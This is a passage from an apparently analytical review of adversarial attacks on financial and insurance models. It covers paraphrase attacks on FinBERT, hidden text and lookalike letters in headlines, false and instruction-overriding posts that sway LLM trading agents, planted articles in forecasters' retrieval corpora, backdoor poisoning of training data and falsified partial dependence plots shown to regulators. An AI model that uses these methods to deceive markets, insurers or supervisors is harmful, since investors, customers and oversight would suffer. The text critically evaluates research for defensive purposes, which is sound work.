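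The ranking makes such errors more likely to be counted as successes. Suppose 100 sentences get 25 paraphrases each, and 50 of the 2,500 paraphrases change the sentiment. If GPT-4o misses a fifth of those, 10 faulty rewrites can pass the check. The target model may well place them far from the original because their meaning is different, so they tend to rank high. If they come from 10 different sentences, they could account for 10 of 30 reported successes, even though the judge was wrong about only 0.4% of all the paraphrases.

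Whether a rewording keeps the same meaning can be debatable, even in an example chosen to show that it does. tommijohnsen opens with a sentence in which operating profit rose 10 percent, from €515 million to €566 million. The rewrite keeps both amounts but drops the percentage, and the classifier labels it neutral. A reader can calculate the percentage, since 566 ÷ 515 is about 1.10. The rewrite still contains "increased" and "up", so the explanation that classifiers fail without such words doesn't apply here.

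When rewording changes a model's label from positive to neutral, it is hardest to judge whether the model made a mistake, because people also disagree about where neutral ends. Replacing "profit surged" with "profit was higher" keeps the fact but softens the tone, which a sentiment model is supposed to measure. A change from positive to negative after the same rewording would more clearly be a mistake.

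Embedding similarity doesn't establish that a paraphrase keeps the original meaning. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari used a small language model to decide which paraphrases were close enough to the original. But "profit rose" and "profit fell" share half their words, so their similarity score can be high even though they report opposite news. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari describe a successful attack as unambiguous evidence of vulnerability, but this is true only if the paraphrase means the same thing as the original.

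The attack's success rate depends heavily on how many rewrites the attacker tries. The test used 185 sentences that FinBERT had originally classified correctly and whose labels all the human annotators had agreed on. Four rewrites per sentence produced a successful one for about 11% of the sentences, 25 rewrites for 31%, and the full set, typically 35, for 39%. A model that classifies the first four rewrites correctly may therefore still fail on a later one. A separate calculation in the same paper covers 184 sentences that apparently changed label, almost the whole sample. The two results are hard to reconcile unless the 39% excludes rewrites that are less similar to the original.

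A tester can avoid most of these problems by asking several people with financial knowledge to label the rewrites without seeing the originals or the model's answers. An attack then counts as a success only if

f(x) = y, H(x′) = y and f(x′) ≠ y,

where f is the model's label, y is the correct label for the original and H is the label that most of the people give the rewrite. The tester should also try paraphrases picked at random. If 20% of those change the answer and the attack changes 30%, most of the weakness is ordinary sensitivity to wording, which would cause errors even without an attacker.

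### Larger language models as readers

tommijohnsen argues that large general-purpose models have become cheap enough to replace classifiers such as FinBERT, and that they understand financial sentences where FinBERT only matches patterns. The GPT-4o attack can't confirm this. GPT-4o was the judge in that experiment, so by design it accepted the sentiment of every successful rewrite. Testing it fairly would require a different judge and rewrites chosen to fool GPT-4o.

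A larger model isn't automatically safe. FinGPT changed its answers less often than the smaller FinBERT did, but still on more than a fifth of the sentences it had trained on. *Mitigating adversarial attacks on transformer models in credit scoring* by Schwab and Kriebel (2026) similarly found that small, neutral changes to a borrower's own description could substantially alter the output of models that score loans partly from that text. The borrower writes the description and gains from a better score, and the lender may have little else to compare it with.

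*Adversarial News and Lost Profits* (Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov, 2026) tested a wider range of models on altered news headlines: FinBERT, FinGPT, FinLLaMA and six general-purpose language models. Some of the changes are invisible to a human reader but still reach the model, which largely removes the dispute over meaning. These changes also require a different kind of access than a company needs to reword its own report, because the attacker has to get the altered characters into the news feed without any software removing them along the way.

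## False or altered news in forecasting and trading systems

A headline passes through several programs before it causes a trade. After it is published, a news vendor or web crawler collects it. A filter identifies the company it concerns and discards it if the investor doesn't follow that company. A model scores the remaining headlines, and a trading rule combines the scores with other data and issues an order. An outsider who can publish text can influence all the later steps without querying the model.

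Rizvani and colleagues built a system of this kind to measure the damage from altered headlines. FinBERT gives each headline a score from −1 to 1, and the system averages a stock's scores over each day and then over seven days. It combines the result with a forecast based on past prices:

signal = w₁ × forecast price change + w₂ × seven-day sentiment,

where the weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1. The system buys if the signal is above a threshold τ, bets on a fall if it is below −τ, and otherwise stays in cash.

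The trading signal averages scores over seven days, so a large change in one day's score may not change an order. On 1 August 2024, nine headlines about the chip maker Nvidia had an average score of 0.50. Negative text that a web page hides from human readers lowered that average to −0.89. This lowers the seven-day average by only 1.39 ÷ 7 ≈ 0.20, which changes the order only if the signal was already close to a threshold.

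The researchers tried this hidden text and one other alteration, which replaces some letters of the company's name with lookalikes from another alphabet. The lookalikes barely affected the sentiment score, but they stopped the filter from recognising the company in 99.1% of 6,012 altered headlines. Hidden text reversed the sentiment of 65.6% of headlines.

Without an attack, the system earned 19.2% in a 14-month simulation with ten large US stocks. The researchers repeated the simulation many times, each time altering the headlines about one stock on one day. The final return fell by an average of 3.7 percentage points with lookalike letters and 3.2 with hidden text. The largest fall was 17.7 points, but one lookalike attack raised the return by 4.6 points.

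These averages are surprisingly large. A version of the system that ignored news earned 7.9%, so all the news about the ten stocks was worth 11.3 points, yet losing one day's news about one stock cost a third of that. Hidden text also did slightly less harm than a missing headline, although it should do more because it reverses the signal instead of removing it. The simulation is probably very sensitive to any early change, since each trade affects how much money is available for later ones. If so, a one-day fault at the news vendor might cost about as much as the attack.

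The attacker needs no access to the trading system but must tamper with a headline, for example by being a dishonest editor or breaking into a publisher's systems.

### A quoted tweet with one word replaced

On social media, an attacker can add text without tampering with anyone else's. In *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2022) used Twitter's quote function, which lets anyone repost a tweet with their own comment. They copied a genuine tweet about a company, replaced one word with a near-synonym, and added the result to a stock-prediction model's input alongside the original tweet.

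The three attacked models predict whether a stock will rise or fall the next day. The data covered 88 stocks from 2014 to 2016. With one tweet and one replaced word, the attack changed 12% to 20% of the predictions that had been correct. A random version of the attack changed 5% to 12%, so searching for the best tweet and word added 5 to 12 percentage points, depending on the model and the search method.

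In a trading simulation with one of the models, a $10,000 portfolio ended at 75% of its starting value without the attack and 43% with it. The attack therefore caused an additional loss of 32% of the starting capital. Because the model lost a quarter of the money even without the attack, few investors would have kept using it long enough to incur that additional loss.

The attack was white-box because its search follows gradients through the target model. Xie and colleagues leave black-box attacks to later work. However, in *Manipulating stock prices with an adversarial tweet*, IBM Research's publicity for the study, one of the researchers says that a manipulator doesn't need access to an investor's model or data. That would be true only if tweets prepared on one model also fooled another, and the reported results all come from tweets prepared on the model under attack.

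The researchers also attacked only correct predictions, which a real attacker could not identify until the next day's prices were known. If the trading simulation used the same selection, it overstates the loss, because a real attacker would sometimes turn a wrong prediction into a right one.

### Fabricated news and trading agents

Newer systems give the news to a large language model and let it choose the trade. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) tests such agents against an attacker who can only post in public. The attacker cannot see the agent's model or instructions, has no money to trade with and never queries the agent. The researchers wrote the false posts once, in ordinary sentences, and didn't adjust them to the agent's reactions.

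The main agent used GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model from OpenAI. It received price data and news for one stock and decided whether to buy, sell or hold, and how many shares to trade. Let π be the agent's decision, m the market data, x the ordinary news and a the false post. The attack succeeds if

π(m, x + a) ≠ π(m, x),

where the comparison covers the action and the number of shares. Any change counts, whether or not it is the one the attacker wanted. Random variation in the model's answers doesn't explain the changes, because the decision stayed the same in all 150 runs without a false post.

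The study covers about 10,000 simulated decisions on 15 US stocks, 6,750 of which were used in the main comparison. False information changed 62% of decisions, while text that tried to override the agent's instructions changed 14%, or 16% without the attempts that told the agent to misuse tools it didn't have. Two of the false reports changed every decision on all 15 stocks. However, the market data for this comparison came from a single trading day, and success depended heavily on the agent's planned action. False information changed an average of 68% of decisions for the ten stocks it planned not to trade and 48% for the five it planned to buy.

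In a separate test with false reports of specific kinds of events, 87% of successful attacks changed the action to the one the attacker intended. This is better evidence of the attacker's control than the 62% figure, which would also include changes in the wrong direction.

*AutoRedTrader (2026)*, an earlier system, adjusts its false posts based on the target agent's reactions, so it needs more access. Wang and Saxena give its success rate as 26.67% on Bitcoin data. The two rates come from different agents, markets and test procedures, so they don't show that unadjusted posts work better.

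Larger models resisted some false posts but not others. Five of the strongest attacks succeeded 65% of the time against GPT-4o-mini, 44% against GPT-4o and 45% against GPT-5. Invented price indicators never fooled GPT-4o, which could compare them with the real ones in its input. It had nothing to compare with reports of invented events at the company, which still changed 93% of its decisions.

The effect of a false post also depends on how the tester presents it. The main experiment put the post at the end of the news with a label marking it as adversarial, which no real attacker would add. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from Anthropic, never changed its decision when the post had this label, but it changed 46% of its decisions when the same content appeared as an ordinary headline at the top of the feed. Testing only labelled posts would therefore have made the model look immune.

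### Why a content filter also rejects real news

An investor who rewords bad news to fool FinBERT relies on the model misinterpreting the text, whereas a trading agent that sells after a false report of a serious scandal has interpreted the report correctly. Selling would be reasonable if the report were true. The experiment didn't include true reports of similar events, so it can't show whether the agent gives false news more or less weight than real news.

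A filter that reads only the text has the same difficulty. If a true report and a false one contain the same words, the filter must give both the same answer. It can look for features typical of false reports, but the useful ones may be typical of real reports too. In one test on a single stock, a false report succeeded every time. Success fell to zero when the researchers removed either its cited source or its urgent wording, without changing the claim, but genuine breaking news also cites sources and sounds urgent.

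Because false reports are rare, a filter can block far more true reports than false ones. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 dramatic reports are false, and a filter blocks 80% of the false ones and 30% of the true ones. It would stop 8 false reports and 297 true ones. An investor who pays for fast news would probably switch it off.

The argument applies to whether a text is true, not to every feature of it. A filter might recognise machine-written articles by their style until the attacker changes it. Researchers tested such a filter in a study of forecasts.

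### Several false articles that agree

Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, attacked language models that search the news to estimate the probability of an event. They used 500 questions with known outcomes, mostly from prediction markets, and a collection of 17.4 million news articles. For each question, the forecaster retrieves the 20 best-matching articles, rates their relevance, summarises those it keeps, makes five forecasts and gives the median as its answer.

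The attacker publishes articles that support one answer and can't see the forecaster or its searches. The researchers put the false articles directly into the collection, so the study doesn't test whether a crawler would find them. The forecasters were versions of two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B.

For the basic Qwen forecaster, one false article per question raised the probability of "yes" by an average of 0.13 and moved 56% of the forecasts that had been below 0.5 to above it. Five articles raised the probability by 0.22 and moved 74%, and ten raised it by 0.27 and moved 89%. One article raised the probability about half as much as ten did, so agreement between articles explains only part of the effect.

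Some forecasts would have changed without false content. Repeating the process without an attack moved 12% of forecasts across the 50% mark, and adding five balanced articles moved 30% upwards. Subtracting that 30% from the 74% leaves 44 percentage points explained by the false content itself. The trading-agent study has no comparison with balanced articles, so part of its 62% might come simply from adding another piece of text.

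The three forecasters were also poor before the attack, with Brier scores between 0.184 and 0.250. The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. The outcome was "yes" for 15% of the questions, and forecasting 15% every time would have scored 0.127. False articles that argued for "no" improved the basic Qwen forecaster's score from 0.250 to 0.217, because it had been giving too high a probability to "yes". Better forecasters might be harder to sway, and Lu and Zhang acknowledge that larger models may be more sceptical.

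Stricter selection of articles made the attack stronger. A version of the Qwen forecaster that kept at most five highly relevant articles was more accurate without an attack, but under attack, on average 3.7 of the five were false. The basic version kept up to ten articles, of which about four were false. The attacker had written the false articles for the question, so they received an average relevance rating of 5.8 out of 6, compared with 3.4 for real ones.

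The publisher's name made almost no difference to the shift, which was 0.21 to 0.22 whether the label named a major news agency or an obscure site. The trading agent, however, ignored a false report once the report no longer cited a source. These results may not conflict, because the forecaster works from summaries, which may leave out the publisher, and changing the publisher's name is different from removing a source from the story itself.

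### From a changed score to a changed price

A false article can change a model's score without changing any order, and a changed order doesn't always move the market price or lose the victim money. When Wang and Saxena fed their agent false good news every day for two months, it ended up with an average of $1,309 more than it would have without the attack, on $10,000 of its own money, mainly because one of the six stocks rose sharply. Repeated false bad news cost it $309. These simulations used historical prices, which the agent's trades could not affect.

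In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) also simulated prices separately. They first showed three newer models, including OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, a false headline about a stock the models held, and all three sold everything. They then put hundreds of agents with this behaviour into an artificial market. With 400 agents, one false headline caused a crash in every run. The trading pause that US exchanges apply to large stocks never started in 300 runs with a false headline.

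The crash happened because every agent sold its whole position in a single order and all the orders arrived within one decision cycle. In a real market, agents would read the news at different times and might not all believe it. The number needed for a crash would also depend on how many buyers there were. The figure of 400 is therefore a poor guide to the number needed to crash an actual stock.

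| Study | Score or forecast | Order | Market price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | 12–20% of correct predictions changed | Simulated trades lost more money | Not tested |
| Rizvani and colleagues | Sentiment reversed or company not recognised | Simulated trades changed | Not tested |
| Lu and Zhang | Probability rose by 0.13 to 0.27 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Wang and Saxena, trading agents | No separate score | 62% of decisions changed | Not tested |
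| Wang and Saxena, artificial market | No separate score | Agents sold everything | Crashed in simulation |

False news has moved stock prices. In 2000, a fake press release about Emulex, a US technology company, cut its market value by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes. On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report of explosions at the White House. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, lost an estimated $136 billion in value within three minutes.

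Neither case shows that automated readers caused the fall. People could read the 2013 tweet too, and some trading programs sell when prices drop without reading any news. Wang and Saxena know of no published estimate of how many automated readers were involved. The hackers also controlled a trusted news agency's account, which an attacker who can only post under their own name would not have.

The number of automated readers is growing. The broker Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 accounts for trading agents by September 2026. The agent in the experiment placed orders worth about $16,000 after a false post, so 150,000 such agents would place orders worth about $2.4 billion. This estimate assumes that every account has the same $20,000 to spend, follows the same stock and reacts the same way. Similar reactions are plausible, since the three models tested for the artificial market all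 sold everything after the same headline, but real accounts probably differ in size and in the stocks they follow.

### What the proposed remedies cost

A trading agent could check where a claim came from before acting on it, for example by trading only on statements that the company has signed or filed with a regulator. It would then miss genuine news that journalists report first, and the price may already have moved by the time the company confirms it. Confirming the source also doesn't show that a statement is true. A company can sign a false statement, and hackers sent the false tweet of 2013 from the Associated Press's real account.

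A check on news sources has to use evidence that the attacker can't forge. When Lu and Zhang accepted articles only from the 2,000 most frequent publishers in their collection, false articles from obscure sites had no effect. But the same articles moved 77% of forecasts, slightly more than without the check, when the attacker put an accepted publisher's name on them.

Asking for several sources helps only if they are independent. In another test, the forecaster read each article separately and took the median of the resulting forecasts. If two real articles each lead to a forecast of 0.2 and every false article leads to 0.8, the median is 0.2 with one false article but 0.8 with five. In the test, this method reduced the effect of one false article almost to the level of random variation, but five still moved 52% of forecasts. Each extra article also requires another run of the model, which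 adds expense and delay.

The filter for machine-written articles flagged unusually predictable wording. At a setting that rejected 5% of real articles, it removed every false one. After the attacker made the false articles' wording less predictable, the filter caught only 31% of them, and the rest still changed 67% of forecasts.

A limit on position size reduces losses from false news even when the agent can't detect that the news is false. If the agent can put only 10% of its $20,000 into a trade based on unconfirmed news, a false post leads to an order of $2,000 instead of $16,000, and a 5% fall costs $100 instead of $800. The limit also reduces the profit from a 5% gain on genuine news from $800 to $100. It must be enforced outside the language model, so that a false story can't cause the program to ignore it. Wang and Saxena found no such limit in the seven trading systems whose code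 they examined, though none of those releases could send orders to a broker. In their artificial market, hard loss limits prevented the crash, as did an automatic halt that didn't wait for the model.

The usual success rate would not show the benefit of a position limit, because it counts any changed decision as a successful attack, even if the agent buys only $2,000 of shares instead of none. Testers also need to report the money at risk.

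Wang and Saxena also propose comparing defences at the same false-alarm rate. One filter might let through 20% of attacks while blocking 30% of real news, and another might let through 35% while blocking 5%. To tell which detects false news better, testers must run both at a setting that blocks, say, 5% of real news. They therefore need to collect genuine breaking stories as well as false ones.

The researchers' best result came from an arrangement in which three analyst agents study a company separately, another agent combines their reports, and a final agent trades. False posts changed only 9% of its decisions, compared with 75% for a single agent in the same test and 74% when the analysts debated with each other. The researchers put the first arrangement's false-alarm rate at about zero, but they compared it with the single agent on only eight decisions with ordinary news, of which just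 one was a trade. The arrangement still needs to be tested on shocking news that is true, because it may ignore that as often as it ignores false reports.

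## Insurance: claims, quotes and explanations given to supervisors

An applicant for car insurance can get a quote online in seconds, change an answer and get another. A claimant may wait weeks for a decision on a damaged car, and can't claim for the same damage again to see whether a different photograph would have worked better. Both are outsiders trying to influence an insurer's model. The insurer may also want to mislead the supervisor who checks its prices, and it has complete access to the model and to the explanations the supervisor receives.

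### What a claimant learns

A claimant can infer how an insurer's software judged a claim even from how long payment takes. Suppose the software pays low-risk claims within two days and passes the rest to a person, who takes two weeks. A claimant paid on the second day knows that the software accepted the claim, and one paid on the fourteenth can guess that the software flagged it and a person approved it.

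A customer who claims once every few years learns very little from the insurer's answers. A garage that bills for 20 customers a month sees 240 answers a year and could work out which repair bills lead to a delay. But every false bill stays in the insurer's files, so if the insurer discovers one, it can go back through the garage's other bills.

### An altered mammogram

Health claims can include medical images, so methods from image research apply here too. Amerirad, Cattaneo and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Artificial Intelligence in Insurance*, review attacks on insurers and build their own example, in which a patient with a benign breast tumour alters a mammogram so that the insurer's software classes the tumour as malignant, which would justify a larger payment.

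The researchers trained a neural network on a public database with 64 benign and 52 malignant images. They then attacked it with projected gradient descent, a white-box method that changes the image in small steps and keeps each pixel within ε of its original value.

| Largest change to a pixel, ε | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 95.9% |
| 0.001 | 92.7% |
| 0.005 | 69.1% |
| 0.010 | 51.2% |
| 0.015 | 43.1% |

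If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, an ε of 0.010 changes a pixel by less than three of the 256 shades of grey in an ordinary digital image. Amerirad and colleagues warn that larger changes fool the network more often but are easier for a trained observer to notice.

At ε = 0.010 the network misclassified about 49% of the images. A claimant gains only when the network classifies a benign tumour as malignant, and the results don't show how many of the errors were of this kind.

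The reported accuracies match whole numbers of images out of 123, but the database has only 116 images of tumours, so the test set seems to include some of the rotated copies that the researchers made to enlarge the dataset. If the network was trained on other copies of the same scans, its reported accuracy before the attack is too high.

An altered scan can look genuine, but the rest of the claim may not fit it. A malignant tumour normally leads to a biopsy, treatment and bills, and the claimant would have to forge those too. Amerirad and colleagues accept that an insurer with more medical data about the patient would find the attack easier to catch. Their experiment ends with the diagnosis and includes no policy, claim amount or payment decision, so it can't be used to estimate how often an insurer would overpay.

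The review also cites a 2020 study by Byra and colleagues that comes closer to query access. It used zeroth-order optimisation, the approach behind ZOO, to alter ultrasound images of fatty livers, which reduced the diagnostic model's accuracy to below 50%. This method needs the model's scores, but a claimant normally sees only whether the insurer pays.

### Claims generated from random numbers

*An Attack Method for Medical Insurance Claim Fraud Detection*, by Yining Pang and Chenghan Li, describes an attack that needs only the outputs of a fraud classifier. Despite the title, the dataset of 1,000 records with 38 fields appears to cover car insurance, since the fields that most influenced the classifiers include incident severity and the amount claimed for a vehicle. The experiment therefore can't show whether altered medical claims would make medical sense.

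The attack uses a generative adversarial network, which normally consists of two neural networks trained against each other. A generator turns random numbers into artificial records, and a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. The discriminator's job is to push the generator towards realistic records. In the training procedure that Pang and Li describe, however, the generator's loss is

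L = BCE(S(x̃), y_target),

where x̃ is the generated record, S is the classifier's answer and y_target is the answer the attacker wants. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, measures how far apart the two answers are. Nothing in this formula rewards a believable claim. A record that combines a trivial accident with a payout for a destroyed car would have a low loss if the classifier accepted it.

The abstract describes subtle changes to real records, but the method starts from random numbers. It is also unclear how the generator's 12 output values become a complete claim, since the dataset has 38 fields. Pang and Li report no check that the generated claims are plausible.

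They report a 99% success rate, measured as the share of batches that deceive the classifier. Their formula doesn't specify how many claims in a batch must pass. If a majority were enough, a batch of ten with six accepted claims would count as a success, even though the insurer would have flagged the other four. They also don't report the number of queries, which matters because each query to a real insurer would be a false claim.

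Random noise, a much simpler attack, reduced XGBoost's accuracy from 81.4% to 7%, nearly as low as the 1% reached by the new method. The noise attack is a random search that continues until it succeeds. Its changes were probably large. If normalisation put every field on a scale from 0 to 1, the noise setting of 0.5 would allow typical changes of half a field's range.

### Edited photographs of damage

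The forgeries insurers describe are much cruder. Admiral, a British insurer, gives two examples in autotrade.ie's *AI being used for fraudulent vehicle insurance claims*. In one, someone changed the number plate in a photograph of a damaged car to claim for the same damage twice. In the other, someone used Photoshop to add damage to the rear of a car.

Aviva, another British insurer, reports a growing number of claims with AI-generated images or manipulated documents, particularly in motor insurance (LBC's *Bogus insurance claims worth £233m detected by Aviva in 2025*). Australian insurers are working together on the same problem and say their defences haven't kept pace (Insurance Business' *AI is making fake claims easy. Australia's insurers are fighting back together* (2026)).

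None of these reports gives the number of claims with edited images, and it can't be worked out from broader fraud figures. The Association of British Insurers (ABI) counted £1.34 billion of detected claims fraud in 2025, up 14% on 2024, according to LBC's *Insurance fraudsters ‘eyeing bigger payouts with average bogus claim at £14,300’*. The number of cases fell by 2.7%, to 93,900. The most common type was exaggerating a loss, which a claimant can do without editing a picture. A City of London Police officer said the detected cases were probably "just the tip of the iceberg", but the undetected ones could involve any kind of fraud.

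Companies that sell fraud detection, such as Verisk, publish more striking numbers. In a survey for Verisk's *AI Editing Tools Are Fueling a New Era of Insurance Fraud* (2026), 36% of consumers said they would consider altering a claim image or document, and 99% of insurers said they had encountered manipulated documents. The first figure measures what people might do, and the second would include an insurer that has seen only one altered document.

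Most of these pictures also differ from the altered mammogram because they deceive the insurer without causing a model error. If a photograph has been edited to show a dent, a damage-assessment model that detects the dent has classified the photograph correctly, just as a trading agent can correctly process a false news report. The fraudster doesn't need to query the model, and making the model resistant to tiny pixel changes wouldn't stop the fraud.

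The insurer has to find out whether the picture shows the real car. In *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026), the law firm Debevoise suggests asking for photographs from several angles, the original image files or a live video in which an adjuster tells the claimant where to point the camera. It also warns that too many checks could delay honest claims or lead insurers to refuse them wrongly. Comparing new photographs with old ones could expose a car with a changed number plate, but if the two claims go to different insurers, those insurers would have to share their photographs.

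### Why a quote gives score feedback

A price gives an applicant more information than a claimant gets from a payment, because it is a number that moves with each answer. Take an invented tariff,

premium = €400 × mileage factor × parking factor × excess factor,

where the excess is the part of any loss that the customer pays. The applicant drives 14,000 km a year and parks on the street.

| Quote | Annual mileage | Overnight parking | Excess | Premium |
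|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14,000 km | Street | €250 | €552.00 |
| 2 | 9,000 km | Street | €250 | €480.00 |
| 3 | 18,000 km | Street | €250 | €624.00 |
| 4 | 14,000 km | Garage | €250 | €460.00 |
| 5 | 14,000 km | Street | €500 | €496.80 |

Each of the last four quotes changes one answer. Dividing €480 by €552 shows that the lower mileage multiplies the price by 0.87. In the same way, a garage multiplies it by 0.83 and the higher excess by 0.90. Three mileage bands, two parking options and two levels of excess give 12 possible prices, and these five quotes are enough to calculate all of them. The cheapest, with low mileage, a garage and the higher excess, is €360.

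This works because the factors multiply. With a tree model, the garage discount might be larger for an expensive car than for a cheap one, so the applicant would need more quotes. But each extra quote takes only a few seconds, whereas a card thief may lose a card for every wrong guess.

Most of this searching can be honest. Choosing a higher excess changes the contract without misstating any fact. An applicant can also ask how much a garage would lower the premium and then decide to rent one. *Insurance fraud tops £1bn*, from the consumer organisation Which?, combines fraud figures with advice on cutting premiums legally. The ABI defines application fraud as deliberately misrepresenting or withholding information to get cover or reduce the premium, which includes claiming to have a garage that doesn't exist to get a lower quote. A tester who counts every lower price as a successful attack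 would therefore misclassify ordinary shopping as fraud.

Some false answers are easier to get away with than others. Kühlem, Otten and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor attacks on DNN and GBDT*, note that a health insurance applicant could slightly misstate their weight without arousing suspicion, while a false weight for a car is easy to disprove. A false age could make the contract ineffective. Amerirad and colleagues describe a similar opportunity in group policies, where someone could alter the text about the members' risks to get them all a cheaper contract.

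The saving also overstates what a liar gains. If the applicant in the example falsely claims low mileage and a garage but keeps the €250 excess, the premium falls by €152, to €400. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a €10,000 loss that year and a 30% chance that the insurer then discovers the lie and refuses to pay. The expected cost of lying is 0.05 × 0.30 × €10,000 = €150, almost as much as the saving.

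That calculation doesn't deter someone who lies on another person's behalf, because the other person bears the risk. In ghost broking, fraudsters sell invalid or manipulated policies through social media, typically to young drivers, who may not know that they are uninsured. A ghost broker can also reuse the results of one search for many customers. Aviva detected more than 105,000 fraudulent applications in 2025 and links a growing share of them to ghost broking.

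The ABI puts the value of fraudulent applications that insurers stopped in 2025 at £1.8 billion, and Professional Security's *Fraud round-up* reports that the number of detected cases rose by 24%. These industry-wide figures don't distinguish an applicant who lied on the first form from one who tested 20 combinations of answers, so they can't show how common quote manipulation is. Insurers' quote records would be better evidence, though people also change their answers to correct mistakes or compare levels of cover.

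### How an insurer could hide the effect of age

Supervisors need to know how a pricing model treats different customers, but a model such as XGBoost combines too many trees for anyone to read. In the United States, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which represents state regulators, asks in its guidance that insurers using tree models provide plots of how each input relates to the prediction. *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2024) shows how an insurer could falsify one common type, the partial dependence plot.

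To plot the effect of age, a program gives every policyholder the same age v, leaves their other details alone and averages the model's predictions:

PD(v) = (1/n) Σ f(v, other details of policyholder i).

It repeats this for each age. Many of the resulting records describe people who can't exist, such as a 20-year-old who has held a driving licence for 30 years. No such customer will ask for a quote, so the insurer can make the model return any value for these records without changing a real customer's price.

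Suppose the model predicts 0.20 claims a year for real 20-year-olds, and the insurer wants the plot to show 0.10 at every age. When the program sets all 100 policyholders' ages to 20, 20 of the records are believable and 80 are impossible. The insurer needs a prediction γ for the impossible ones such that

0.2 × 0.20 + 0.8 × γ = 0.10,

which gives γ = 0.075. The plot now shows 0.10 at age 20, although the insurer still treats every real 20-year-old as twice as risky.

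To separate real from impossible records, Xin and colleagues train a classifier, c. They create artificial records by drawing each field at random, independently of the others, and teach c to tell these from real ones. The modified model is

a(x) = f(x) if c(x) = 0, and g(x) if c(x) = 1,

where f is the original pricing model and g supplies the compensating predictions, such as 0.075.

The researchers tested the attack on a French motor insurance dataset with 99,918 records. An XGBoost model predicted the number of claims from 14 inputs. Two of these, the driver's age and how long the driver had held a licence, had a correlation of 0.92. The attack used a second classifier to choose the right compensation, and it flattened the plots for age and vehicle value in a single model. The researchers describe age as relatively unimportant in this model, so the attack had less to hide than it might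 elsewhere.

Strong correlations make the attack easier but aren't necessary. In a simulation where every pair of inputs had a correlation of only 0.3, the modified model kept the original prediction for 92% of real records on average. c misclassified the other 8% as artificial, which in a pricing model could mean charging some customers the wrong premium. Making c stricter about which records it classifies as real generally hides the effect better but changes more predictions for real records.

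The attack also works badly when few records are impossible. If only 20 of the 100 records in the example were impossible, γ would have to be −0.30, a negative number of claims that would look odd to anyone who examined individual predictions. Xin and colleagues acknowledge that compensating predictions may fall outside the normal range. They demonstrate the method but don't report any insurer using it.

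### What a supervisor could check

Because the average hides the manipulation, a supervisor can ask to see each policyholder's curve. In the example, 80 of the 100 curves would pass through exactly 0.075 at age 20. Xin and colleagues found that this check helps only if the plot shows all the curves, because plotting the 10th and 90th percentiles revealed far less. They add that an insurer could probably adapt the attack to make the curves look less suspicious.

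The attack leaves the predictions for real policyholders almost unchanged, so a supervisor could also average those predictions at each age. In this example, the average would be 0.20 for 20-year-olds, while the plot shows 0.10. Such a gap can arise without deception, because young drivers tend to have less experience and different cars, and a simple average mixes those effects with age.

The supervisor could help to separate them by requesting predictions for matched pairs, such as two drivers aged 30 and 35 who have the same car and claims history and have each held a licence for ten years. This is a black-box test in which the supervisor makes the queries. The invented drivers must be believable, or the modified model may treat them as artificial and return the compensating prediction.

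A supervisor who checked that the insurer uses the model it submitted wouldn't detect the attack, because the modified model both sets the prices and produces the plots. Reading the code might reveal the attack, but Xin and colleagues assume that supervisors can't read it. An insurer could also train one new model on the altered predictions. This would leave no separate classifier to find, but would give the insurer less control over the plots.

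The NAIC suggests that regulators ask for a table of correlations between inputs. The table shows where impossible records are likely, but the simulation shows that a plot can be misleading even when correlations are low. Switching to another explanation method may not help either, because earlier researchers fooled LIME and SHAP in a similar way. Xin and colleagues advise against using partial dependence plots to show that a model doesn't discriminate. They recommend a simpler model that people can interpret directly, if it predicts about as well.

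They also think an insurer could adapt the attack to falsify measures of each input's importance. For example, California requires three mandatory factors to carry more weight in car insurance prices than any optional factor. An insurer could make an optional factor appear less important than it is.

### Planting records in the training data

A dishonest broker or branch might supply some of the data an insurer's model learns from. Kühlem and colleagues tested backdoor attacks, a form of data poisoning that uses this kind of access. The attacker adds records that share a pattern, such as a particular illness, city and job, and gives them all the same desirable outcome. The model then predicts a better outcome for a customer who matches the pattern.

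One experiment trained a tree model and a neural network on 13,904 health insurance records to predict how much each person would claim. Adding a single record with a low claim to the training data roughly halved both models' predictions for an identical person, partly because the models had memorised that record. A better test used 20 people who shared a pattern with the added record but differed in other ways. Their median prediction also dropped quickly, though by less. The models' overall error barely changed, so an insurer monitoring only that error would probably miss the attack.

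Models that detect car insurance fraud were much harder to influence. The attacker usually had to add at least 200 copies of a record to a training set of 12,335 before the model accepted even that record as genuine. The one exception needed only 40 copies to fool the neural network, largely because the record used a misspelling of "Mercedes" that appeared only three times in the training data. When the added records shared a pattern but varied in other ways, the attack mostly failed.

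Kühlem and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference. The health data had fewer fields and more rare values, and the health models were more complex. The fraud models also flagged nearly half of all claims in the test set, so getting a claim accepted took more effort.

Unlike an applicant who tests answers on a quote form, a backdoor attacker needs access to training data but doesn't have to search for a good answer once the pattern works. The backdoor restricts who can benefit, because customers can't easily change their city or illness to match a pattern. The insurer may also remove the planted records as duplicates or drop the relevant fields before training.

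## Reducing what an attacker can learn and gain

Banks and insurers can make attacks less worthwhile by revealing less, relying more on facts the attacker can't set, training their models on altered records, and limiting what a successful attack earns. But a bank can't hide from a fraudster whether it accepted a payment, and an insurer can't hide its price from someone asking for a quote.

### Revealing less with each answer

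A service that returns scores can round them. In the toy payment model, rounding to one decimal place gives payments of €601 and €599 at a new merchant the same score, 0.6, so the attacker can't calculate a slope from them. But payments further apart, such as €700 and €500, score 1.0 and 0.2, which gives the correct slope of 0.004 per euro. Returning only "accept" or "block" hides more, although bisection still got close to the boundary in six queries.

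Card thieves see only decisions anyway, so rounding mainly helps when outsiders can query the model directly.

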